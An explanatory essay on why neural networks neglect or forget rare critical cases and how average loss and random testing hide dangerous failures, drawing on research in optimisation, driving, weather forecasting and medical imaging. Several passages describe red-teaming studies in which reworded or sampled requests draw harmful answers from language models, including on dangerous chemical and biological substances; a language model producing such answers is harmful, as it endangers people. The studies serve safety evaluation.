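Rare cases are learned slowly even when every step uses all the data. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain why with a simple example. Each class has its own weight w, with a best value of 0 and a loss of w²/2, and the average loss weights each class by its frequency p. With a learning rate of γ, gradient descent gives

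w after t steps = (1 − γ × p)^t × (starting value of w)

At a learning rate of 1, the weight for a class that makes up half the data gets halfway to its best value in one step, while the weight for a class that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data takes about 6,900 steps to get halfway. Raising the learning rate helps only a little. The limit is 2/p, where p is the most common class's share of the data, which is 4 here. Above that, the most common class's weight ends each step further from its best value.

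To test this on images, Kunstner and colleagues kept the ten original classes of MNIST digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half the data. Gradient descent on the full data set made almost no progress on that half, while the optimizer Adam made progress on both. Similarly, when the language model GPT-2 Small was trained in batches on Wikipedia text, plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the least frequent words, while Adam improved on words of every frequency.

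Kunstner and colleagues also proved a result for an idealized problem in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes have nothing in common. With very small steps, the loss on a class under gradient descent is proportional to 1/(p × t). Under sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount regardless of the gradient's size, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on p. They use sign descent as a simplified version of Adam, and the two performed similarly in their experiments.

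Gradient descent usually learns common classes faster because their examples share features and push the weights in the same direction. If every example is nearly unrelated to every other, even within a class, the network learns each one separately and all classes improve at the same speed despite the imbalance. Kunstner and colleagues mostly measured training loss, which can fall on a rare class because the network memorizes its few examples.

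Adam's advantage is probably smaller when the rare case is missing from most batches, though Kunstner and colleagues did not quantify this effect. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, so the average step for a noisy weight is about the learning rate times the ratio of signal to noise. For the child weight and batches of 256, that is roughly 16% of a full step if ordinary scenes have no effect on the weight, and roughly 0.16% if s equals g. Under plain gradient descent, the average step is 0.01% of what it would be if every scene contained a child. Adam therefore reduces the disadvantage of rare cases without removing it. Its scaling also has a drawback. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, it allowed tiny but steady gradients to lower the scores of missing words.

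### Which examples benefit at the edge of stability

The limit on the learning rate in the example above also applies to whole networks. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum along a given direction by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If γλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it. In practice, the highest curvature often rises during training until γλ is about 2 and then stays near that level, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability, and at a learning rate of 0.01 it occurs at a curvature of about 200.

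Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, asked which examples benefit from training at the edge of stability. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 photographs and tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, typical images with the wrong label, and images altered to be far from their class average. When the network reached the edge of stability, they made two copies. One kept the same learning rate, and the other trained at half that rate, which moved it away from the edge for a while.

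After adjusting for the difference in step size, the copy at the edge learned the altered and mislabelled images faster, while the other copy learned the typical and boundary images faster. A group of images benefited only if it pushed the weights along the direction of highest curvature. When Kwag and colleagues altered each image by the same distance but in a random direction, the pushes no longer added up and most of the advantage disappeared. Unusual examples therefore benefit only if they are unusual in the same way.

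A group's gradient also has to stay large for the group to benefit. The main experiments used squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an image's gradient shrinks as the network assigns more probability to its label, and only the mislabelled images still benefited.

This is modest evidence that a high learning rate helps with unusual cases. Kwag and colleagues did not test Adam, and they chose their groups for being atypical or mislabelled, not for being rare. Each group made up 0.5% of the data, 50 times the share of the child scenes. The advantage of the altered images also appeared with two or three classes of another image set, but not with five or ten.

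### Forgetting between visits

A network can also lose what it learned from a rare example before the next one appears. In shuffled driving data, about 39 batches pass between one scene with a child and the next, and each update can weaken the braking response if the network makes errors on scenes that overlap with the ones containing a child.

Toneva and colleagues counted losses of this kind as "forgetting events", in which a network misclassifies an image it previously classified correctly. Networks had more of them on harder images. Scrambling the pixels of MNIST images in a fixed way lowered the share of images that the networks never forgot from 91.7% to 75.3%.

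The most forgotten images tended to be unusual examples of their class, and they were often mislabelled. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the network forgot the mislabelled ones most often, and it either never learned or later forgot every one of them. Engineers therefore can't tell from a count of forgetting events whether an image shows a rare danger or has the wrong label.

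Another of their experiments suggests that training on ordinary examples does little to preserve a network's performance on unusual ones. They took 5,000 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained a new network on the two sets in turn. Training on the forgettable images barely affected performance on the never-forgotten ones, but training on the never-forgotten images severely reduced performance on the forgettable ones.

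Later work found that most forgetting in shuffled training is temporary. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two pretrained image networks on retinal scans and bird photographs and tested every training image after each epoch. The networks never forgot 55% to 77% of the images after learning them. Among the rest, a correctly classified image had a 2% to 5% chance of being misclassified after the next epoch, and a misclassified one had a 47% to 70% chance of being classified correctly again. Less than 1% of all images were forgotten and never relearned. If the chances of forgetting and relearning stayed constant, a forgettable image would be misclassified about 3% to 10% of the time, and training could end at one of those times.

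Two runs of the same network tended to forget the same images (correlations of 0.37 to 0.59), but the overlap between different networks was smaller (0.19 and 0.30). The size of a class did not predict how quickly the networks forgot its images. This is weak evidence about the effect of rarity, because Daga and Ramu sampled the unbalanced retinal scans so that every class appeared about equally often.

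In language models, researchers can follow a single fact from one exposure to the next. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted passages about invented people and places into the pretraining of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. The probability the model gave to the right answer rose after each appearance, then declined until the next. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but neither gained more per exposure later in pretraining.

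The share of the gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues extended this line to zero to estimate how long the gain takes to disappear. They suggest that a model can't learn a fact if the interval between exposures is longer than some threshold, however long training lasts. Smaller batches made the estimated time dozens of times shorter, measured in training text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a similar "memorization window" for reused text. If the text comes up again after this window has passed, the model has already forgotten it.

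Whether such a threshold exists depends on the end of the forgetting curve, which Chang and colleagues extrapolated. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that forgetting levels off at a baseline, which is higher for larger models. If part of the gain from each exposure is permanent, even widely spaced exposures will eventually add up. Factors other than frequency also affect learning and forgetting. In *LMEnt* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model forgot 5.2% of facts with more than 1,000 mentions between checkpoints and learned 8% of those with one to ten mentions.

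### What longer training can and cannot fix

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, derive a simple formula for the balance between learning and forgetting. Suppose a batch contains the rare case with probability q, each such batch closes a fraction a of the gap to the right response, and every step then removes a fraction d of what the network has learned. On average, the strength of the response approaches

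(1 − d) × a × q / (d + (1 − d) × a × q)

where 1 means fully learned. For the child, q is about 2.5%. If each visit closes half the gap, the response levels off at 93% when a step removes 0.1%, at 55% when it removes 1%, and at 10% when it removes 10%. At 1%, it gets 90% of the way to its limit in about 100 steps, and any amount of further training adds very little.

The formula is only a rough guide to real networks. When Gao and colleagues trained a small network with different amounts of forgetting, the frequency needed to retain an association rose much more steeply with forgetting than the formula predicts. But the timing of exposures clearly mattered. They trained three networks on the same examples, placing the extra repetitions of selected associations early, evenly or late. With forgetting of 1.2% per step, the networks retained 23% of the selected associations after early repetition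 and 99.5% after late repetition. However, late repetition also reduced the share of other associations retained from 46.5% to zero.

They produced this forgetting by shrinking the weights at every step, much more strongly than is usual. With no shrinkage, late repetition raised the average probability of the right answer by less than 2 percentage points. *Hubble* (2025), which did not use such an extreme setting, also found that language models remembered inserted passages better if the passages came late in training.

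Longer training fixes slow learning when forgetting is weak, because the noise averages out and gradient descent eventually learns the rare class. This can take a long time. In the idealized problem of Kunstner and colleagues, a class with one example in 10,000 takes 5,000 times as long to learn as one that makes up half the data. Adam can shorten this time considerably. But extra passes through the same 1,000 child scenes show the network no new children, so it may only memorize those scenes.

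Training for more steps does not raise the limit set by forgetting, shorten the interval between visits, or remove a capacity threshold. It also doesn't guarantee that the network will be right about a particular scene when training stops. A lower learning rate near the end can help with that, and Chang and colleagues found that it slowed forgetting, but it also makes each visit less effective. If a and d shrink in the same proportion, the limit in the formula hardly changes. A larger q, meaning more frequent visits, does raise the limit.

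## Why a good average can hide a dangerous failure

A network that has never learned to brake for a child can still score very well on the usual measures, because they average its results over many cases. This average depends on how often the network makes mistakes, not on how much harm each mistake does. Safety engineers consider the two separately. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity (how bad the result is).

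To compare the two measures, divide all cases into kinds. Let p be the share of cases of one kind, e the network's error rate on that kind, and h the harm that one such error does. Adding up over all kinds gives

error rate = Σ p × e

expected harm per case = Σ p × e × h

Both formulas rank networks in the same order if every error does the same harm, but when some errors are worse than others, the network with fewer errors can do far more harm overall.

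### From a low average loss to failure in every rare case

The argument that ordinary training leaves room for this has three premises:

- Training lowers the average loss over the data.
- An ordinary loss function takes no account of harm.
- A network can have a nearly perfect average loss and still fail in every rare critical case, if those cases make up a small enough share of the data.

Wu and Hilton (2024) warn in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a model can do well on average and still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs, which can become much more common when conditions change. Errors also differ in harm, but Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard loss functions give every example equal weight. Cross-entropy treats dangerous and harmless confusions alike, although it is much worse for a car to mistake a person for road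 than a bus for a truck.

The remaining premise has a short proof. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and rare critical cases make up a share p of the data. If L_ordinary and L_rare are the average losses on the two groups, the overall average is

L = (1 − p) × L_ordinary + p × L_rare

L_rare is at most 1, so the rare cases add at most p to the average loss. A network with zero loss on ordinary cases and a loss of 1 on every rare case has an average loss of p. If one case in 10,000 is rare, p is 0.0001, so an average loss of 0.0001 or more does not rule out failure on every rare case.

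The same equation shows how good the average would have to be to offer any protection. Since L_ordinary cannot be negative,

L_rare ≤ L / p

An overall average loss of 0.001 gives a limit of 10 on the average loss in scenes with a child, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. If each failure to brake has a loss of 1, the overall average would have to be at most 0.00005 to guarantee that the network brakes in at least half of those scenes.

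Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a very confident mistake can add more than p. But a network can keep even this loss low while ignoring the child. Take a simplified task in which the car should brake only for children, and a network that gives braking a probability of one in 10,000 in every scene. Its average loss is

−0.0001 × ln 0.0001 − 0.9999 × ln 0.9999 ≈ 0.001

If the car takes the more probable action, it never brakes.

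### Half the errors and a thousand times the harm

A company might be choosing between two models. One case in 10,000 is rare and critical, and an error in such a case does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate on ordinary cases | 1% | 0.5% |
| Error rate on rare critical cases | 0% | 100% |
| Overall error rate | 1.00% | 0.51% |
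| Expected harm per case | 0.01 | 10.0 |

A company that chose by accuracy would pick Model B, which makes about half as many errors as Model A but does about 1,000 times as much harm.

The figure of 100,000 is arbitrary, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Over 10,000 cases, A makes about 50 more ordinary errors than B and one fewer error in a rare case. A is the safer model whenever a rare error does more harm than about 50 ordinary ones, as an error involving a child in the road clearly does.

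### How far the argument goes

The proof shows that a network like Model B can exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Training doesn't pick at random among all the networks with a low average loss. A network that learns to brake for adults may also brake for children, and some rare cases are easy. For example, a car that stops for any large object in its lane will stop for a sofa on the motorway, even if it has never come across one before.

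Rarity also depends on how people group the cases. A child in the road may be one scene in 10,000, while a person in the road is one in 500 and a child in a red coat chasing a dog at dusk never occurs. Described in enough detail, every scene is unique. The bound holds for any grouping, so it can't be used to predict which groups a network will fail on. Those groups depend on which inputs the network treats alike, and people can't always guess this well.

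In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick anyone, and estimated how often other models would answer harmfully. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an estimated chance of about one in 8 million. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, which most people would have put in the same group as the original, the estimated chance was 28%.

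Some loss functions do reflect harm. Squared error on a steering angle, for example, penalizes a big swerve more than a small one. Engineers can also account for harm deliberately by giving rare cases more weight in the loss, but they have to know about the harm beforehand. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify the conditions in which a car will drive. When electric scooters appeared, many data sets had no category for them, so a detector would generally have labelled their riders as pedestrians.

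Penalizing a rare failure during training may not eliminate it either. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoid bodies to stay standing, with a large penalty for falling. One of these agents still fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Its failure rate did not decrease steadily with further training, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that falls had become too rare to provide a strong training signal, despite the penalty.

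Too much caution also causes problems. If a child appears once in every 10,000 scenes, a system that brakes needlessly in 1% of ordinary scenes does so about 100 times for every child. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods for predicting events this rare tend either to miss them or to raise many false alarms.

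### Random tests miss the same cases

Tests on randomly chosen cases have the same weakness as the average loss. If a network fails once in 10,000 cases, the chance that n random tests include no failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/10,000)

A network that fails once in 10,000 cases has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. That chance drops to 5% at about 30,000 tests, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure to say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. In general, the number of tests they need is about three divided by the failure rate they want to rule out. Strictly speaking, they have to start again whenever they retrain the network.

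A test that measures harm instead of errors can still miss the danger, because it may include no rare, critical cases. With 10,000 random cases, the chance of this is 37%. Model B's measured harm per case is then about 0.005, half that of Model A, although Model B's true expected harm is 10.

Ruling out rare failures by testing can take an impractical number of trials. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that considers one accident caused by its car worse than the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To rule out a rate above one accident per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident. For much rarer failures, Wu and Hilton note that a sample with no failures can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

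Realistic test cases help, but they can still miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they set the limit of detection at about one in 33,000. They also warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

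Engineers can avoid this problem when they already know which case to worry about. They can test Model B on 1,000 scenes with a child, and it will fail every time. But random testing is poor at finding dangers that nobody has thought to list.

### Searching for failures

One alternative is to look for failures deliberately. Paul Christiano describes a general version of this idea in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, and he judges a learning system separately on the probability that it causes a catastrophe and the reward it earns if it does not. A high reward therefore can't make up for a catastrophe the way many small successes can in an average.

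The method needs an oracle, a judge who can look at any record of observations and actions and decide whether it is catastrophic. A record should count only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation that it could reasonably be expected to handle. The judge can assess invented situations as well as real ones, so training can cover a danger before it has ever occurred. In principle, it works like this:

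1. Run the system in every possible environment.
2. If any run is catastrophic, add its record to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the system and search again.
3. Let the system act in the real world only when the search finds no catastrophe.

This search doesn't depend on how often a danger occurs in the real world. Christiano notes that the process must end if the system is a competent learner, but that searching every environment would take an exponential amount of computation. He therefore proposes adversarial training, in which a second system takes the role of the environment and learns to cause catastrophes. The hope is that if this adversary can't cause one, the real world won't either. Christiano thought this approach had serious problems and would not work on its own.

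Christiano also assumes that some way of acting never leads to catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader of the post objected that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments will produce a catastrophe whatever the system does. Counting an outcome as a catastrophe only if the system made a terrible decision avoids this problem, but the judge then has to recognize bad decisions. Christiano expected people to be able to do that for weak systems, but to need help from AI for powerful ones.

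*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. Researchers trained a language model to filter out story continuations in which someone is injured. People, some of them using software tools, then looked for continuations that the filter wrongly let through, and the researchers also generated paraphrases of earlier successful attacks. Training on these examples did not make the filter worse on ordinary ones. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a model can get better at rare cases without getting worse at common ones, which is not possible in the choice between Models A and B.

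Uesato and colleagues made the search for failures much more efficient. Because a trained agent may fail too rarely to provide many examples, they used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew thousands of random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

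They tested the method on the humanoids and on agents driving a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. For the typical humanoid, random testing needed about 110,000 attempts to find a fall, while the guided search needed 33. For the typical driving agent, random testing needed about 1,000 attempts to find a crash, and the guided search needed 5. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall by random testing, they would have needed more attempts than they had used to train the humanoid.

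A search that favours dangerous cases exaggerates how common failures are, but importance sampling can correct for this. Each failure counts in proportion to how often its starting conditions occur naturally, divided by how often the test used them:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (natural probability / test probability), summed over the failures

If engineers raise the share of child scenes from 0.01% to 10%, each failure in such a scene counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. A network that fails in every child scene will fail about 100 times in 1,000 tests. Its estimated failure rate is then 100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000, which is correct. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate a humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000.

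They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In random testing, 36 never failed, so the results gave no reason to prefer one of those over another. The guided method chose a version that was more than three times as reliable.

The method relies on weaker versions of an agent failing in similar ways to the final one. This is plausible for a case the agent has never learned, but less plausible for one it has forgotten. The earlier versions handled the forgotten case correctly, so the predictor would probably rate it as safe.

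### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how likely a model is to fail on another try. A language model usually chooses its words at random according to their probabilities, so it may refuse a request once and later answer it harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave models 313 harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most probable next word. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

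Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened. For each request in a small test set, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer. They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the set grows. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests a pattern for the threshold p that only one request in n exceeds:

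−log p ≈ C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten highest-risk requests in the test set. According to this formula, making the set ten times as large always multiplies log p by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in rarity, the chance will be about 0.2% (10⁻²·⁶⁷) for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful answers, but estimating the chance of one for each request could reveal the rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴.

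Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

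These are good results for such small samples, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The forecasts covered sets at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, and the new requests came from the same source as the old ones. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer required many samples. Angell and colleagues later reduced the number of samples needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference with importance sampling. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

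A forecast of this kind also needs near misses in the test set. If the test set leaves out a dangerous kind of request and the model handles everything else well, the fitted curve will not show the danger. This could happen with the child in the road, since a car that always stays well clear of other vehicles may still not react to a child.

Even a good estimate may be too high or too low, and which error is worse again depends on the harm. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. Their own method often did best when errors in both directions counted about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

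The estimate also depends on which inputs people choose to sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and found that the probabilities varied substantially with the source of the prompts. The paper therefore uses its results to compare models under fixed conditions, not to predict how often users will see such answers. Similarly, a car's failure rate measured mostly on motorways is a poor guide to how often it will fail on the streets around a school.

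## Evidence from weather forecasting, medical imaging and driving

When a deployed system fails in an uncommon situation, outsiders can rarely tell why, because companies seldom publish their training data or earlier copies of their networks. Weather forecasting is a partial exception, because much of the training data is public and researchers can retrain a network without the rare events.

### Training without strong cyclones

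*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network can forecast the strongest storms after training only on weaker ones. The researchers used FourCastNet, which predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and takes its own prediction as the next input. They trained it on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather.

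They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm. They prepared five versions of the training data:

| Version | What is missing |
| --- | --- |
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3 to 5 storms), 25% of the total |
| Random removal | A different 25%, with no strong cyclones among them |
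| No Western Pacific | Samples with strong cyclones in that ocean basin |
| No North Atlantic | Samples with strong cyclones in that ocean basin |

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version of the data, each starting from different random weights, and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. In these data, a Category 5 storm is one whose pressure stays below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

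One of the storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data, or on data with random removals, reached a pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken and then slowly strengthen. The pressure in their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which would have made Lee a moderate Category 3 storm. Results for the 20 storms together were similar. If a storm was already strong when the forecast began, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training data.

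The networks failed because their training data contained no strong cyclones, so they had none to forget or neglect. The random removal also rules out the smaller amount of data as the explanation. The failure did not show in the usual scores, because networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker storms and even on the paths of the strongest ones.

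The reduced data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, but these were not enough for the network to learn how tropical cyclones behave at such pressures. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when moisture condenses.

Strong cyclones in one ocean helped the networks forecast those in another. Networks trained without strong cyclones from either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still predicted that every test storm in the missing basin would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the networks trained on the full data for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms and worse on the rest, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The Western Pacific accounted for about half of the samples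 removed from the "no strong cyclones" version, and the North Atlantic for only about 9%.

People often suggest building physical laws into such networks to help them with extremes. Sun and colleagues checked one of these laws, the balance of forces in the winds around a cyclone:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the strength of gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the training data contained strong cyclones, so breaking it can't explain why only one group of networks failed.

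The experiment covers one early model and one kind of extreme event. Even the networks trained on the full data somewhat underestimated the strongest storms, perhaps because strong cyclones were too rare in the training data or because the networks blurred them.

### Heavy rain in Dubai

In April 2024, an area 100 km by 100 km around Dubai received an average of about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest figure for that area in the training data of three AI weather models was 33 mm. Two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute this to heavier storms of the same kind elsewhere in the training data. They call learning from storms in other places translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker storms in the same place.

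To test this explanation, researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which no such storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 mm. GraphCast still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

The network in this experiment lost an ability it had already learned, so strictly speaking this is a case of forgetting. But the new data contradicted the old, whereas in ordinary forgetting the new data may only leave the old material out. The contradiction also makes this experiment weaker evidence than the one that removed cyclones, because a network that learns a ceiling of 30 mm for this kind of storm elsewhere might apply it to Dubai too, however it arrived at its original forecast. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous test would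 require training from random weights, which was too expensive.

GraphCast's forecasts showed something closer to neglect of rare cases. Its training data included storms of this kind with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, yet its five-day forecasts for five later storms of 90 to 100 mm peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

Such networks also tend to smooth out fine detail, so rarity is probably not the whole explanation. If a network predicts heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, the error adds to the loss twice, where the rain was predicted and where it fell, so predicting moderate rain over a wider area is safer. The third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The event was equally rare in the training data for both forecasts, so rarity can't explain the difference.

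### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a record whenever the weather at a location exceeded anything in the 1979 to 2017 data for that month. This gave 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

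Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The further a temperature exceeded the previous heat record, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

Later work complicates this conclusion. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted false alarms as well as misses. These are their results for heat records in 2022:

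| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that were false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

A test that includes only the occasions when a record occurred doesn't penalize false alarms, which gives an advantage to models that frequently predict records. Under another measure, which counts false alarms, the AI models did better than HRES at longer ranges. But that measure can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. The opposite weighting would probably make more sense for heat warnings, where a miss can lead to deaths. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their tendency to predict too many or too few extremes, the models differed little in information.

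The AI models in these two comparisons give a single forecast, and most such models learn by minimizing squared error. The forecast that minimizes this error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 42 °C, and there is a 10% chance of 45 °C and a 90% chance of 35 °C. The average is 36 °C, so even a network that has learned the exact chance of a record will not predict one. This failure comes from the choice of loss, not from forgetting or neglect.

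Ensembles avoid this problem by giving a set of forecasts that cover the range of possible weather. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one. Every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too low for 39% to 45% of the heat records over land in 2022, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The range was 9% to 17% for one AI ensemble and 11% to 21% for the other. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities for extreme heat.

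So AI models are not generally worse at forecasting record heat. This is compatible with the failure on unseen cyclones, because a record for one place and month may be ordinary weather elsewhere, in which case the training data contain similar events.

Cyclone strength has remained harder to forecast. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI ensemble FGN forecast storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. The training data may be part of the cause, since ERA5 understates the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes a model trained on both atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database that predicted storm strength better than specialized models such as HAFS. This fits the idea that the earlier training data lacked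 the necessary information, although comparing different models does not isolate the effect of the database.

### A collapsed lung without a chest drain

In medical imaging, a category such as "lung cancer" can contain several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks. If the labels do not separate these kinds, a good overall score can hide poor performance on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

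Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. It can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so an X-ray with a drain usually shows a patient who is already being treated and is at much lower risk.

A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then measured the network's AUC separately for cases with and without a drain. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

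| Pneumothorax images | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

(If all three figures used the same healthy images and the 80% share, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, so the comparisons probably differed in some way.)

The network was worst at the cases where a correct answer mattered most. Neglect is a plausible explanation if the training data contained enough untreated cases to learn from. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested only the finished network, so it may also have learned these cases and later forgotten them. They also name reasons other than frequency: a drain is easy to see, and the labels were more reliable for images that contained one.

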